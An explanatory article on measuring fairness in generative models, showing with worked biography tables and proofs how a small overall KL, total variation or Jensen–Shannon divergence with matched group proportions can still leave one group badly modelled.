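# How a small overall divergence can hide large differences between groups in generative models

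## What overall and group divergences measure

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, short biographies or rows of a census table, and then produces new ones of the same kind. Companies use these models to write and illustrate, and statisticians use them to make artificial records that others can study or train software on without seeing real people's records. In both cases, people want to know how closely the output resembles the real thing. When the examples are about people, fairness also requires asking whether the resemblance is as close for women as for men, or for a small ethnic minority as for everyone else.

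Researchers usually make these questions precise by treating the real data and the model as two probability distributions. The target distribution, P, gives the probability of each possible example in the population that the model should reproduce. The model distribution, Q, gives the probability that the model produces that example. Training searches for a Q close to P among the distributions that a given kind of model can express. Models rarely match P exactly, so the definition of "close" matters.

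### Three divergences on one small table

Suppose that real biographies come in only four kinds, about female athletes, female scientists, male athletes and male scientists. Two fifths of the biographies are about women, and half of the people in each group are athletes. A model generates biographies of men in exactly the right proportions, but three out of four of its women are athletes.

| Kind of biography | P | Q | P/Q | KL term (bits) | Total variation term | Jensen–Shannon term (bits) |
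|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, athlete | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.1170 | 0.05 | 0.0145 |
| Woman, scientist | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.2000 | 0.05 | 0.0245 |
| Man, athlete | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, scientist | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.0830 | 0.10 | 0.0390 |

The last three columns come from f-divergences, a family of measures that information theorists have studied since the 1960s. Each member of the family has its own convex function f, meaning a function whose graph runs straight or bends upwards, with f(1) = 0. One takes the ratio of P to Q for each outcome, applies f to it, and averages the results with Q as the weights:

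D(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) · f( P(x) / Q(x) )

For images and other continuous data, an integral over probability densities replaces the sum. Where Q(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined, so the definition adds the probability that P gives to that region, multiplied by the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. An outcome with the same probability under P and Q has ratio 1 and adds nothing. Individual terms can be negative, as the first row shows, but the total is never negative because f is convex.

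The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) uses f(t) = t log t, so the sum becomes Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). With base-2 logarithms, it is the number of extra bits per item needed to store data from P with a code designed for Q, which is 0.083 here. Swapping P and Q changes the value to 0.075.

Total variation has f(t) = ½|t − 1|, so it is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. It also equals the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any single event. In the table, the event with the largest difference is "the biography is about a woman scientist". Its probability is 0.20 under P and 0.10 under Q, so the total variation is 0.10.

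The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M), which compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q). Its function is f(t) = t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2), and its value in the table is 0.039 bits. The table uses the full sum, as *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) does, although many authors halve it.

That paper uses f-divergences to measure fairness partly because developers already train models with them. Fitting a language model by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising KL divergence. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, typically have a training objective related to Jensen–Shannon divergence.

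### The largest value a divergence can take

The worst possible model never produces anything that occurs in the target. Wherever Q puts its probability, P is zero, so the ratio is 0 and these outcomes contribute f(0). All of P's probability lies where Q is zero, and contributes the limit of f(t)/t. The total is

f(0) + lim f(t)/t, as t → ∞.

This is the ceiling for every f-divergence. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) credits the result to Vajda, who also showed that every value between zero and the ceiling is the divergence between some pair of distributions. For total variation, both parts are ½, so the ceiling is 1. For Jensen–Shannon, both parts are 1 bit, so the ceiling is 2 bits. For KL, f(0) is 0 but f(t)/t is log t, which grows without limit, so KL has no finite ceiling.

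Ordinary mistakes show the difference. If the model stops writing about women scientists and gives their share to women athletes, Q becomes 0.40, 0, 0.30 and 0.30. Total variation rises to 0.20 and Jensen–Shannon to about 0.25 bits. KL becomes infinite, and would even if the missing kind made up only one real biography in a million. A divergence with a finite ceiling responds much less to rare omissions, because it cannot exceed its ceiling multiplied by the total variation. *f-divergence Inequalities* attributes this bound to Basu and colleagues and proves that no smaller constant would work. An omission of one in a million therefore contributes at most two millionths of a bit to Jensen–Shannon.

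Total variation within a single group is also at most 1, however badly the model fits that group, whereas a group's KL divergence has no upper bound. How much a small overall divergence can hide therefore depends a good deal on which divergence is reported.

### FID, precision and recall

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the most familiar score for images, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To calculate it, one passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, summarises each set of features by its mean and covariance, and takes the Fréchet distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. FID depends on how far apart the features lie, not on the ratio of P to Q, so it is not an f-divergence. Two quite different distributions score zero if their features have the same mean and covariance.

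A single score also leaves open what kind of mistake a model makes. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) recalls a case in which two models had similar FID scores although their images differed in realism and in variety. Precision and recall separate the two. Both rest on the support of a distribution, which is the set of outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero:

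- Precision = Q(support of P), the fraction of outputs that fall where real data lie.
- Recall = P(support of Q), the fraction of real data that the outputs cover.

The model that never writes about women scientists has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 1, because everything it writes could be real. If a model covered all four kinds but a tenth of its output described impossible lives, such as that of a pitcher who retired before he was born, it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.90.

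In this form, the two measures can miss errors in group proportions. The model in the table scores a perfect 1 on both, despite its surplus of women athletes, because P and Q have the same support. Researchers therefore also draw a curve of precision–recall pairs, one for each value of a weight λ, with precision Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)) and recall Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ). *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (2024) identifies the usual precision and recall as the two extremes of this curve. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal one minus the total variation. Both are 0.90 for the model in the table, so the middle of the curve reflects the error.

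The precision-recall curve is linked to total variation because both are based on f-divergences. *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows* (2023) derives every point of the curve from an f-divergence with f(t) = max(λt, 1) − max(λ, 1). A good model has high precision and recall but a low divergence.

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) estimates the support of a distribution over photographs from samples, because the support cannot be listed. It draws a ball around the features of each real image, with a radius equal to the distance to that image's k-th nearest neighbour among the real images. Precision is the fraction of generated images whose features fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the fraction of real images whose features fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around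 the generated images. One difficulty is that both measures depend on the features, k and the sample size.

### Groups, their shares and their divergences

Measuring fairness requires sorting the outputs into groups. Vérine and colleagues assume a function that assigns every possible output a value of a sensitive attribute, such as gender, so that each output belongs to exactly one group. In their experiments, they classify faces with an image classifier and biographies by counting pronouns. In tabular data, the attribute is a column. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) allows several such columns and treats each combination of their values as a group, so the groups still do not overlap.

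A group's share is the fraction of a distribution that belongs to it. In the table, women have a share of 0.40 in both P and Q. To see how well the model handles women, we discard everyone else and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Doing this for a group a gives the within-group distributions Pₐ and Qₐ. Among women, athletes and scientists each have probability 0.50 in the target, while in the model athletes have probability 0.75 and scientists 0.25.

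The group divergence is D(Pₐ‖Qₐ), with the same f as before. The overall divergence is D(P‖Q), on the undivided distributions.

| Measure | Overall | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (bits) | 0.083 | 0.208 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon (bits) | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0 |

On each measure, the women's divergence is two and a half times the overall one, because the overall figure here is the average of the group figures, weighted by group share. Overall precision and recall are also weighted averages of the group figures. For the model that leaves out women scientists, recall is 0.80 overall, 1 for men and 0.50 for women.

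Comparisons within groups are also useful outside generative modelling. *KL Divergence Estimation with Multi-group Attribution* (Gopalan, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical researcher with patient records from two outbreaks of a disease, who finds that the outbreaks differ and wants to know how much people of a certain age contribute to the difference. Andrey and colleagues suggest measuring the difference within a group with either KL or the Wasserstein distance, which is not an f-divergence and reflects how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. All of these comparisons require the group to appear in both distributions. If a model never produces a group, Qₐ is undefined, and the failure appears in the group's share instead.

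Most earlier work on fairness in generative models considered only the groups' shares and used one of two requirements. Matched proportions means that each group has the same share in Q as in P. Equal proportions means that all groups have the same share in Q, whatever their shares in P. In practice, each requirement allows differences of up to a tolerance δ, between a group's shares in P and Q for the first and between any two groups' shares in Q for the second. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec found no standard names for these requirements, and in February 2026 they introduced "matching generative odds" for the first and "equalized generative odds" for the second.

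A model can match the target distribution P exactly and also produce groups in equal proportions only if the groups are equally large in P, which they often are not. In the collection of Wikipedia biographies that Vérine and colleagues use, about a quarter of the subjects are women, so a model with equal proportions would write about women roughly twice as often as the collection does. The model's makers may well want this, but it departs from P and so raises the overall divergence, just as an unintended error would.

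Two models with the same total variation from P can make different errors. The model in the table writes about women and men in the right proportions, but its biographies of women are distorted. A second model, which produces each of the four kinds of biography with probability 0.25, writes about women half the time, which is too often. Within each group it is exactly right, so both group divergences are zero. The total variation from P is 0.10 for both models. Their KL divergences differ, at 0.083 bits for the first and 0.029 for the second, but you can't tell from either value whether the error is in the proportion of women or in what the model writes about them.

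A check of proportions, by contrast, misses differences within each group, because it merges athletes with scientists and compares only the totals for women and men. Those totals are 0.40 and 0.60 under both P and the first model, so every f-divergence on the merged table is zero. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, recommends that auditors compute precision and recall separately for each subgroup. That takes more data and work, and it would be unnecessary if a small overall divergence and correct proportions were together enough to show that a model is accurate within each group.

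## The case for relying on overall fit and group proportions

If a model matches the target distribution exactly, each group has the same share in both, and the outputs within each group have the same distribution too. This is true even of groups that nobody thought to record, so a developer who achieved a perfect fit would not have to decide which groups matter. The course notes *f-Divergence* show that an overall f-divergence of zero guarantees an exact match if f is strictly convex at 1. KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon all meet this condition.

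Real models never reach zero divergence, so the case for overall measures also depends on showing that a nearly perfect fit keeps the error small in every group.

### The overall divergence as an average over groups

Suppose that the model produces every group in the right proportion. Vérine and colleagues prove that the overall divergence is then the average of the group divergences, weighted by group share:

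D(P‖Q) = Σₐ πₐ · D(Pₐ‖Qₐ)

Here πₐ is the share of group a, which is the same in P and Q. The proof uses only the definition of an f-divergence and the fact that each output belongs to exactly one group.

1. The divergence is a sum of terms Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x)), one for each possible output x. One can add up the terms for each group separately and then add the groups together.
2. The probability of an output is the probability of its group multiplied by the output's probability within the group. For an output in group a, P(x) = πₐPₐ(x) and Q(x) = πₐQₐ(x).
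3. In the ratio P(x)/Q(x), the two shares cancel and leave Pₐ(x)/Qₐ(x).
4. The terms for group a therefore add up to πₐ · Σ Qₐ(x) · f(Pₐ(x)/Qₐ(x)).
5. For real outputs that the model never produces, the definition adds their probability under P, multiplied by the limit of f(t)/t. Within group a, that probability is πₐ times the corresponding probability under Pₐ, so this part also carries the factor πₐ.
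6. Together, the two parts for group a make πₐ · D(Pₐ‖Qₐ), and adding up the groups gives the formula.

The shares cancel only because they are the same in P and Q. The rest of the proof does not depend on the choice of f, so the result holds for every f-divergence. For the table of biographies, the result gives 0.40 × 0.208 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.083 bits.

### The limit set by a group's share

Divergences are never negative, so no single group's term can exceed the total. Dividing by the share gives a limit for each group:

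D(Pₐ‖Qₐ) ≤ D(P‖Q) / πₐ

A group reaches this limit when the model reproduces all the other groups exactly. The women in the table reach it, so their divergence was 1/0.40 = 2.5 times the overall one.

A small overall KL divergence strictly limits the divergence within large groups. If one group makes up 95% of the population and another 5%, an overall divergence of 0.02 bits means that the divergence is at most 0.021 bits within the larger group, but it can be as high as 0.4 bits within the smaller one. A divergence of 0.4 bits is a substantial error. It occurs, for example, when half of the people in a group are athletes and half are scientists, but the model writes about athletes 83% of the time.

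A low overall total variation can fail to limit the error within a small group. If the overall value is 0.05 and the group makes up 5% of the data, the limit for the group is 0.05 divided by 0.05, which is 1, the highest value total variation can take. The model could produce nothing that resembles any of the group's real members while the other 95% of its output was perfect.

| Group's share | Highest KL in the group if overall KL is 0.02 bits | Total variation in the group that this KL permits, at most | Highest total variation in the group if overall total variation is 0.05 |
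|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The third column comes from Pinsker's inequality, by which KL in bits is at least 2.885 times the square of the total variation. Because of the square, the limit on total variation grows more slowly than the limit on KL as groups get smaller. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the limit on KL is 20 times the limit for the whole population, but the resulting limit on total variation is only about 4.5 times as large. Someone who wants to rely on a single overall number is therefore better off with KL.

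The limit can also be used to set a training target. If the overall KL is below 0.0025 bits, KL is below 0.05 bits in every group with a share of at least 5%, so one training objective would protect all such groups. This target is hard to reach for long texts, because the KL divergence of a text is the sum of the divergences of its successive words. The limit is also a worst case, and a model's group divergences may well be far below it, though Vérine and colleagues prove that unequal group errors are possible at any overall divergence above zero.

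KL has another advantage over total variation, which is that any complete omission makes it infinite. *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) notes that nothing else makes it infinite when the number of possible outputs is finite. A finite overall KL therefore rules out the complete omission of any group, or of any kind of person within a group, however rare. With total variation, the omission of a twentieth of the population can occur even when the overall value is only 0.05.

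The guarantee applies only when a model omits a group completely. Suppose one real biography in a thousand is about a deaf scientist. A model that got everything else right could write such a biography about once in three billion attempts, so that users would almost never see one, and still have an overall KL divergence of only 0.02 bits.

### When the proportions do not match

If a group's share in the model differs from its share in the target, the shares no longer cancel. For KL, the error in the shares separates out neatly. Write pₐ for the group's share in P and qₐ for its share in Q. Then

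KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ pₐ · log(pₐ/qₐ) + Σₐ pₐ · KL(Pₐ‖Qₐ)

The first sum is the KL divergence between the two sets of shares, and the second is the average of the group divergences, weighted by the shares in P. Information theorists call this decomposition the chain rule, and *Non-Stochastic CDF Estimation Using Threshold Queries* (2023) gives a short proof. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the product of the share ratio pₐ/qₐ and the within-group ratio Pₐ(x)/Qₐ(x). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging each part over P gives the two terms. Gopalan and colleagues apply the rule to a single group and everyone outside it to attribute part of the overall divergence to that group.

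A model can make both errors described in the previous section, writing about women half the time instead of two fifths of the time and making three out of four of them athletes. The four kinds of biography then have probabilities of 0.375, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25. The overall KL is 0.112 bits, of which 0.029 come from the wrong share of women and 0.083 from the distorted biographies of women. Each part equals the overall KL of a model that makes only that error.

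The chain rule strengthens the case for overall fit because every term in it is zero or more. The KL within a group therefore can't exceed the overall KL divided by the group's share in P, whether or not the proportions match. A small overall KL also limits errors in the shares, but only loosely for small groups, so there is good reason to check the proportions as well. With an overall KL of 0.02 bits, a group that makes up 5% of the population could fall to 2.2% of the output if the model made no other mistake.

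Correcting the proportions can therefore never make the overall KL worse. Suppose a developer sorts the outputs by group and randomly discards some from the groups that appear too often. This procedure, known as rejection sampling, changes the shares but not the distribution within each group. Once the shares match those in P, the share term is zero and the rest of the sum is unchanged. For the model with both errors, KL would fall from 0.112 bits to 0.083, but the biographies of women would be just as distorted as before.

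Other f-divergences do not separate in this way. In the example, total variation is 0.10 for the shares, 0.25 among women, and 0.175 overall. If the model wrote about women 30% of the time instead of 50%, still with three athletes to every scientist, the first two values would stay the same but the overall value would fall to 0.125. Having too few women and too many athletes among them would nearly offset each other in the share of women athletes, which would be 22.5% of the output, close to the correct 20%.

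The reason is that f now applies to a product of two ratios, and most convex functions do not split a product into separate parts. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) states that KL is the only f-divergence that changes by an amount independent of the first distribution when the second is multiplied by a constant. A wrong share multiplies all of a group's probabilities by the same constant, so its effect on KL is the same however well the model reproduces the group.

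According to *f-Divergence*, KL is the only member of the family with an ordinary chain rule. The chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², has a special one that weights each group by pₐ²/qₐ. If women make up 40% of the target, their weight is 0.32 when the model writes about them 50% of the time and 0.53 when it writes about them 30% of the time. The weights need not add up to 1, so the second term is no longer an average.

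Total variation lacks the decomposition but still gives the limit. By the triangle inequality, total variation within a group is at most the overall value divided by the group's share in P, whatever its share in Q. For a small group, that bound may be too large to rule anything out.

### Why researchers concentrated on proportions

Much of the work on fairness in generative models started from a problem with the data. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) point out that datasets built to be representative are usually small, while large ones, such as images scraped from the internet, can under-represent some groups. Training normally gives every example equal weight, so a model can reduce its average error most by concentrating on the majority. When they trained BigGAN, a large image generator, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs,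 about 67% of the faces it produced were female.

Models can also make an imbalance worse. Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*, report that generated data usually have a larger group imbalance than the training data, and cite Tan and colleagues for the same finding. In the image generators they study, if most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, a request for blond people produces an even larger majority of women. A user who changes only the requested hair colour and sees the gender change may conclude that one causes the other.

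Wrong group proportions can do harm even when every image is convincing. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) mention racial bias in generated faces of suspects, and less accurate diagnosis after developers add generated examples to medical datasets. They describe equal representation as a more widely used definition of fairness than equal quality.

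Shares are also much easier to measure than divergences. One generates outputs, sorts them into groups and counts them. With 10,000 outputs, this gives the share of a 5% group to within about half a percentage point, apart from any sorting errors. That precision is the same for short phrases and detailed photographs. But Gopalan and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for a reasonable estimate of KL divergence grows with the number of possible outputs, which can grow exponentially with the number of features.

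These reasons make it sensible to check proportions first, but they are weaker reasons for checking nothing else. Shares being easy to count has no bearing on how well the model reproduces the people in each group.

### What the methods control

Choi and colleagues wanted to correct proportions without labelling anyone's gender or race. Their method needs a large biased dataset and a small reference dataset with the desired composition. They train a classifier to distinguish the two. If the classifier gives a photograph a probability c of coming from the reference set, c/(1 − c), adjusted for the sizes of the two sets, estimates how many times more common such photographs are in the reference set than in the biased set. When they train the generator on both datasets, they weight each photograph from the biased set by this estimate and give those from the reference set a weight of 1.

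If women make up 90% of the biased set and half of the reference set, the ideal weights are 0.56 for each woman and 5 for each man. This calculation assumes that the two datasets differ only in their shares of women and men, so that the women in one look like the women in the other, and likewise for the men. Choi and colleagues make the same assumption in their theoretical analysis. The assumption is reasonable if the biased collection missed some men at random, but it would fail if, say, most of its photographs of men came from old newspapers.

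To judge the result, Choi and colleagues introduced fairness discrepancy, which measures the distance between the groups' shares in the reference set and their shares in the output. Reweighting reduced it by up to 34.6% on average, with images of comparable quality. The reference set determines whether the measure tracks matched or equal proportions.

Nam and colleagues control group shares separately for each kind of request. During training, they encourage the generator to produce images that a biased classifier tends to get wrong, because these often show the minority, such as blond men. After training, they use rejection sampling to match either the shares in the data or a balance the developer chooses.

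Teo and colleagues studied how to measure each group's share of a generator's output, without changing the generators. Researchers normally count groups with an automatic classifier and treat the result as correct if the classifier is accurate. To test this, they had people label about 9,000 images from each of two GANs and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. A gender classifier that was about 97% accurate still misjudged the gender share in one GAN's output by 4.98% of its true value.

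Such errors arise when a classifier makes more mistakes about one group than about another. If it recognises 94% of women and 99% of men, and 65% of the images show women, it will label about 61% of the images as women (0.65 × 0.94 + 0.35 × 0.01). Teo and colleagues' correction, CLEAM, uses the classifier's known error rates to estimate the true share, and it reduced the error of 4.98% to 0.62%. They also note that the 2.35% improvement for gender that Choi and colleagues reported, using the same type of classifier, is smaller than the measurement error. Counting group shares is therefore easy only if someone has checked the classifier.

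The reweighting method also depends on having enough reference data to estimate the weights. Um and Suh (2023), in *A Fair Generative Model Using LeCam Divergence*, replaced the weights with a penalty that works with a reference set as small as 1% of the training set. Their generator minimises a mixture of two divergences:

(1 − λ) · D(P_biased‖Q) + λ · μ · LC(P_reference‖Q)

The first term keeps the images close to the large dataset, so that they look realistic. The second term pulls the output towards the small balanced dataset. The developer chooses λ, and a higher value brings the shares closer to balance but lowers image quality. The constant μ sets the scale of the penalty. LC is the LeCam divergence, an f-divergence equal to the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))²/(P(x) + Q(x)) over all outputs. *Regularizing Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2021) found it robust when data are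 scarce, because its values stay moderate even where the ratio of P to Q is extremely large or small.

Um and Suh tested the method on CelebA photographs with nine women to every man, using a reference set a tenth the size of the training set. In one sample of output, 54% of the faces were female, compared with 57% for Choi and colleagues' method. When the reference set was only 1% of the training set's size, the average fairness discrepancy was 0.146, compared with 0.344 for reweighting. With the larger reference set, they also tried other divergences in the penalty. The discrepancy was 0.039 for LeCam, 0.077 for KL and 0.087 for Jensen–Shannon.

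Um and Suh judge fairness by group shares, but the penalty compares the whole output with the whole reference set, so it measures overall fit to a balanced target. A balanced target suits the argument for overall fit. If two groups each make up half of the target and the model matches those shares, neither group's divergence can be more than twice the overall divergence. With four equal groups, the limit is four times. The limit is looser for small groups only because their share is small, and a balanced target gives them a larger share.

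The protection depends on how good the fit is, however, and a small reference set captures little of the variety in men's faces. Um and Suh also calculated FID separately for each gender, which few others had done. With the larger reference set, FID was 9.3 for women and 14.5 for men, although the two groups appeared in nearly equal numbers.

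## The case that a good overall fit can leave one group badly modelled

Groups can differ in quality, as they do in Um and Suh's images, even if the overall divergence is tiny and every group has exactly the right share. Vérine and colleagues prove this for any target whose groups are equally large.

### The theorem

Take a target P in which K groups have equal shares, and a divergence whose function f is continuous. Write C for the ceiling of that divergence. Choose any overall divergence ε between 0 and C, and any gap γ between 0 and ε. Then some model distribution Q has the same group shares as P, an overall divergence of exactly ε, and one group w for which

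D(P_w‖Q_w) ≥ D(Pₐ‖Qₐ) + γ, for every other group a.

With an overall KL of 0.05 bits, for example, a model Q can match every group's share exactly and still have a KL 0.04 bits higher in one group than in any other. Because the groups have equal shares in P, Q satisfies both matched proportions and equal proportions, so neither requirement rules out the gap.

Vérine (2025) gave an earlier version, with the same ranges for ε and γ, in *Fairness in Generative Modelling*, a set of slides for a June 2025 seminar. That version omitted the condition that the groups in P must be equally large. The February 2026 paper, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds it. If the groups in P differed in size, Q could not have equal shares and also match those of P.

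### Building a model with a chosen gap

The proof starts with a lemma about a single distribution R. For any value strictly between 0 and C, there is another distribution with the same support whose divergence from R is exactly that value. One can build it by moving probability between two regions.

1. Choose a region A of possible outcomes, and let α be the probability that R gives it.
2. Let the new distribution give A a different probability, β, and everything else 1 − β. Within each region, keep the relative probabilities as they were.
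3. The ratio of old to new probability now has only two values, α/β inside A and (1 − α)/(1 − β) outside it. The divergence is therefore β · f(α/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − α)/(1 − β)).
4. If α and β are both ½, nothing has moved and the divergence is zero. As α approaches 1 and β approaches 0, the new distribution puts almost all its probability where R has almost none, and the divergence approaches C.
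5. The formula is continuous in α and β, so on the way from zero to C it passes through every value in between.

The women in the table of biographies are an example of this construction. Region A contains the athletes, α is 0.50 and β is 0.75, so the KL divergence is 0.208 bits.

The lemma assumes continuous data so that a region of any desired probability exists. If there were only two equally common kinds of women's biography, α would have to be ½, and total variation among women could not exceed ½, whatever proportions the model gave them. Photographs and long texts have so many possible outcomes that this restriction hardly matters.

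To prove the theorem, Vérine and colleagues use the lemma to give one group a divergence of ε + γ(K − 1)/K. They give each of the other K − 1 groups a divergence of ε − γ/K, then combine all the groups in equal shares. The first group's divergence is exactly γ higher than the others'. Its excess over ε equals the other groups' combined shortfall, so the average divergence, and therefore the overall divergence, is still ε.

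Suppose women and men each make up half of the biographies, and half of each group are athletes. The following models all have the right shares of women and men and an overall KL of 0.05 bits.

| Model | KL, women (bits) | KL, men (bits) | Athletes among women | Athletes among men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0.05 | 0.05 | 63% | 63% |
| Gap of 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 65% | 60% |
| Largest possible gap | 0.10 | 0 | 68% | 50% |

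The model with no gap is also an example of a general result. Vérine states that at every overall divergence below the ceiling, some model has matched proportions and the same divergence in every group. This follows from the lemma by setting each group's divergence to ε. An auditor who knows only the shares and the overall KL can't tell which of the three models is in use.

### How large the gap can be

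Vérine and colleagues conclude that a model with perfect proportions can still be "arbitrarily" unbalanced in quality. This is true of KL divergence when only the proportions are fixed, because KL has no upper bound. Total variation is bounded, but one group can still be modelled perfectly while another has the maximum divergence. If the overall divergence is also fixed at ε, no group's divergence can exceed ε divided by its share, which limits the gap between groups.

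The theorem proves that gaps of up to ε are possible, but when the overall divergence is small, the gap can reach Kε with K equal groups, and a smaller group can have an even larger gap. "Arbitrarily" is fair if the groups can be as small as one likes, but wrong for two groups of equal size, where the gap is at most 2ε.

The theorem overstates the possible gap between groups when a divergence has a finite ceiling and the overall value is large. Suppose that the ceiling is 2, as it is for Jensen–Shannon in bits, and that two equal groups have an overall divergence of 1.5. The two group values must average 1.5 and neither can exceed 2, so the largest possible gap is 1, with one group at 1 and the other at 2. The theorem allows any gap below 1.5, but a gap of 1.4 would require one group to have a divergence of 2.2, which is impossible. The June 2025 slides and the February 2026 paper both contain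 this error.

The correct limit is easy to derive. Suppose that a group with share π has a higher divergence than all the others. The gap is largest when the other groups share whatever error remains equally, and it is

largest gap = the smaller of ε/π and (C − ε)/(1 − π).

The first expression applies when the group's divergence can account for all of the overall error without reaching its maximum, so the other groups are modelled perfectly. The second applies when the group's divergence is at its maximum and the other groups account for the remaining error. KL divergence has no maximum, so only the first expression applies to it.

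| Overall Jensen–Shannon (bits) | Gaps the theorem claims, for equal groups | Largest gap, share of 50% | Largest gap, share of 10% | Largest gap, share of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.99 |
| 1.00 | below 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 1.50 | below 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The smallest group can have by far the largest gap when the overall divergence is 0.05, but it has the smallest gap when the divergence is 1.5. A group of 2% can account for only a little of such a large error, so the other 98% must be badly modelled too.

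For K equal groups, the range in the theorem is correct as long as ε is at most C · K/(2K − 1). This limit is two thirds of the ceiling C with two groups and close to half with many groups. The error therefore doesn't affect models with a good overall fit, which matter most here, and one extra condition on γ would correct it.

### An example with a large overall divergence

Vérine and colleagues illustrate the problem with Gaussian distributions. The overall Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1, but it is 0.02 in one group and 1.98 in the other.

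The scale probably runs from 0 to 2, because the common alternatives don't allow a value of 1.98. The full sum has a maximum of about 1.39 with natural logarithms, and half the sum, measured in bits, has a maximum of 1.

An overall value of 1 is then half the maximum possible divergence. A divergence can't exceed its maximum multiplied by the total variation, so total variation must be at least 0.5 overall and at least 0.99 in the badly modelled group, where almost nothing the model produces resembles the group's real members.

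Someone who checked only the proportions would accept this model, but someone who also checked the overall fit would probably reject it. The example is therefore better evidence against relying on proportions alone than against relying on both checks. A group could have a divergence of 1.98 while the overall value was 0.05 only if it made up at most about 2.5% of the population.

### Two sets of altered faces

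To show the same effect with photographs, Vérine and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to produce small pictures of faces. The model was trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs with gender labels. The researchers filtered the output to get the desired proportions of women and men, then damaged it in two ways. They added random noise to make the images less realistic, which lowers precision. They also replaced some images with copies of others, randomly flipped left to right, to reduce variety, which lowers recall.

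The first set had mild noise added to every image and duplicates of 20% of the images in each group. The second had no noise added to the images of women, strong noise added to the images of men, and duplicates only of men. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Set of images | Precision, all | Precision, women | Precision, men | Recall, all | Recall, women | Recall, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
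| Both groups damaged mildly | 79.1 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Only men damaged, more severely | 77.1 | 95.9 | 66.5 | 60.3 | 91.2 | 1.5 |

The two sets have almost the same overall figures, but in the second set the generated men cover only 1.5% of the real men, while the generated women cover 91% of the real women. In the first set, where both groups receive the same treatment, their recall differs by only three percentage points, so the measurement itself is unlikely to explain the gap of about 90 points in the second.

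However, an overall recall of 60% does not indicate a good fit by this generator's standards. The women in the second set are its undamaged output, with a precision of 96% and a recall of 91%. A developer who knew this would see from the overall figure that something had gone wrong, but not that nearly all of the lost coverage was among men.

Exact overall recall always lies between the groups' values, but an estimate from samples can fall outside that range. In the first set, estimated recall is 60% for everyone but only 45% and 48% for the two groups. This is likely because the estimate depends on which images are near one another. When women and men are pooled, a real photograph of a man can count as covered because it lies close to a generated image of a woman. You therefore can't reliably work out one group's recall by subtraction, even if you know the overall recall, the groups' shares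 and the other group's recall.

Vérine and colleagues created the damage themselves, so their experiment is evidence about what overall scores can miss, not about how generators normally fail. They also found gaps in unaltered models, though much smaller ones.

### Whether training produces such models

The theorem covers every possible distribution, whereas training selects one from those that a given kind of model can express. The proof also works whichever group is modelled badly, so it gives no reason to expect the error to fall on a particular group. Predicting which group will be affected requires looking at what training minimises.

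Suppose 90% of biographies are about men, of whom 60% are athletes, and 10% are about women, of whom 30% are athletes. A very simple model gets the shares of men and women right but can only use one proportion of athletes for everyone. Maximum likelihood sets this proportion to the population average of 57%.

| Population | Athletes in the output | KL, women (bits) | KL, men (bits) | KL, overall (bits) |
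|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% women, 90% men | 57% | 0.214 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 50% women, 50% men | 45% | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.067 |

In the first population, KL is about 80 times as high for women as for men, although the overall KL is small and the model reproduces each group's share exactly. Ordinary training produced this gap, without any deliberate damage, because it weights each group's divergence by the group's share. If women and men were equally numerous, the same procedure would fit them almost equally well. The overall KL would be higher, at 0.067 bits, so a developer comparing the two models by overall KL would prefer the one that distorts women three times as much as the other does.

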